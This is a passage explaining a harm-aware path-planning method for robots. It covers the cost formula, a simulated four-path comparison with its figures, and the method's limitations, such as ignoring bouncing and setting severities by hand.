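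A planner can also choose its path with possible harm in mind. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, assume that a household robot will sometimes fail whatever its designers do, and add the expected harm to the cost of each path:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_t \left[ V_t + w \sum_{i,j} P_t(i,j)\, S(i,j) \right]$$

$V_t$ is the cost of the movement at step $t$. $P_t(i,j)$ is the probability that part $j$ of the robot, or something it carries, harms person or object $i$ if a failure happens at that step. $S(i,j)$ is how serious the harm would be, and $w$ is the weight given to that harm. A robot carrying a bottle of hot water would then pass a person at a greater distance than a robot carrying an empty bottle, even if a collision were equally unlikely.

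They compared four paths for a simulated arm that carried an object across a table and might drop it on other objects. The arm made 60 runs on each path, with a 25% chance of a drop in each:

| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total at $w$ = 1 | Average harm in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
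| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The planner would choose path 2 because it has the lowest total, but path 2 caused 14 times as much harm in the simulation as path 3, whose total is almost the same. It would choose path 3 if $w$ were above about 1.2, and path 4 if $w$ were above about 4.7. The predictions correctly ranked path 4 safest and path 2 least safe, but they rated path 1 slightly safer than path 3 when it was much worse. Each path had only about 15 drops, so a few unlucky ones may explain part of the difference.

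The method needs its own model of what can go wrong. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the probability of harm from how far the carried object overlapped the things below it, seen from above. This estimate leaves out bouncing and rolling. They set the severities by hand, at 10 for some objects and 2 for others, and the scene contained no people. A planner working near a person would also have to predict where the person will be when the robot fails.
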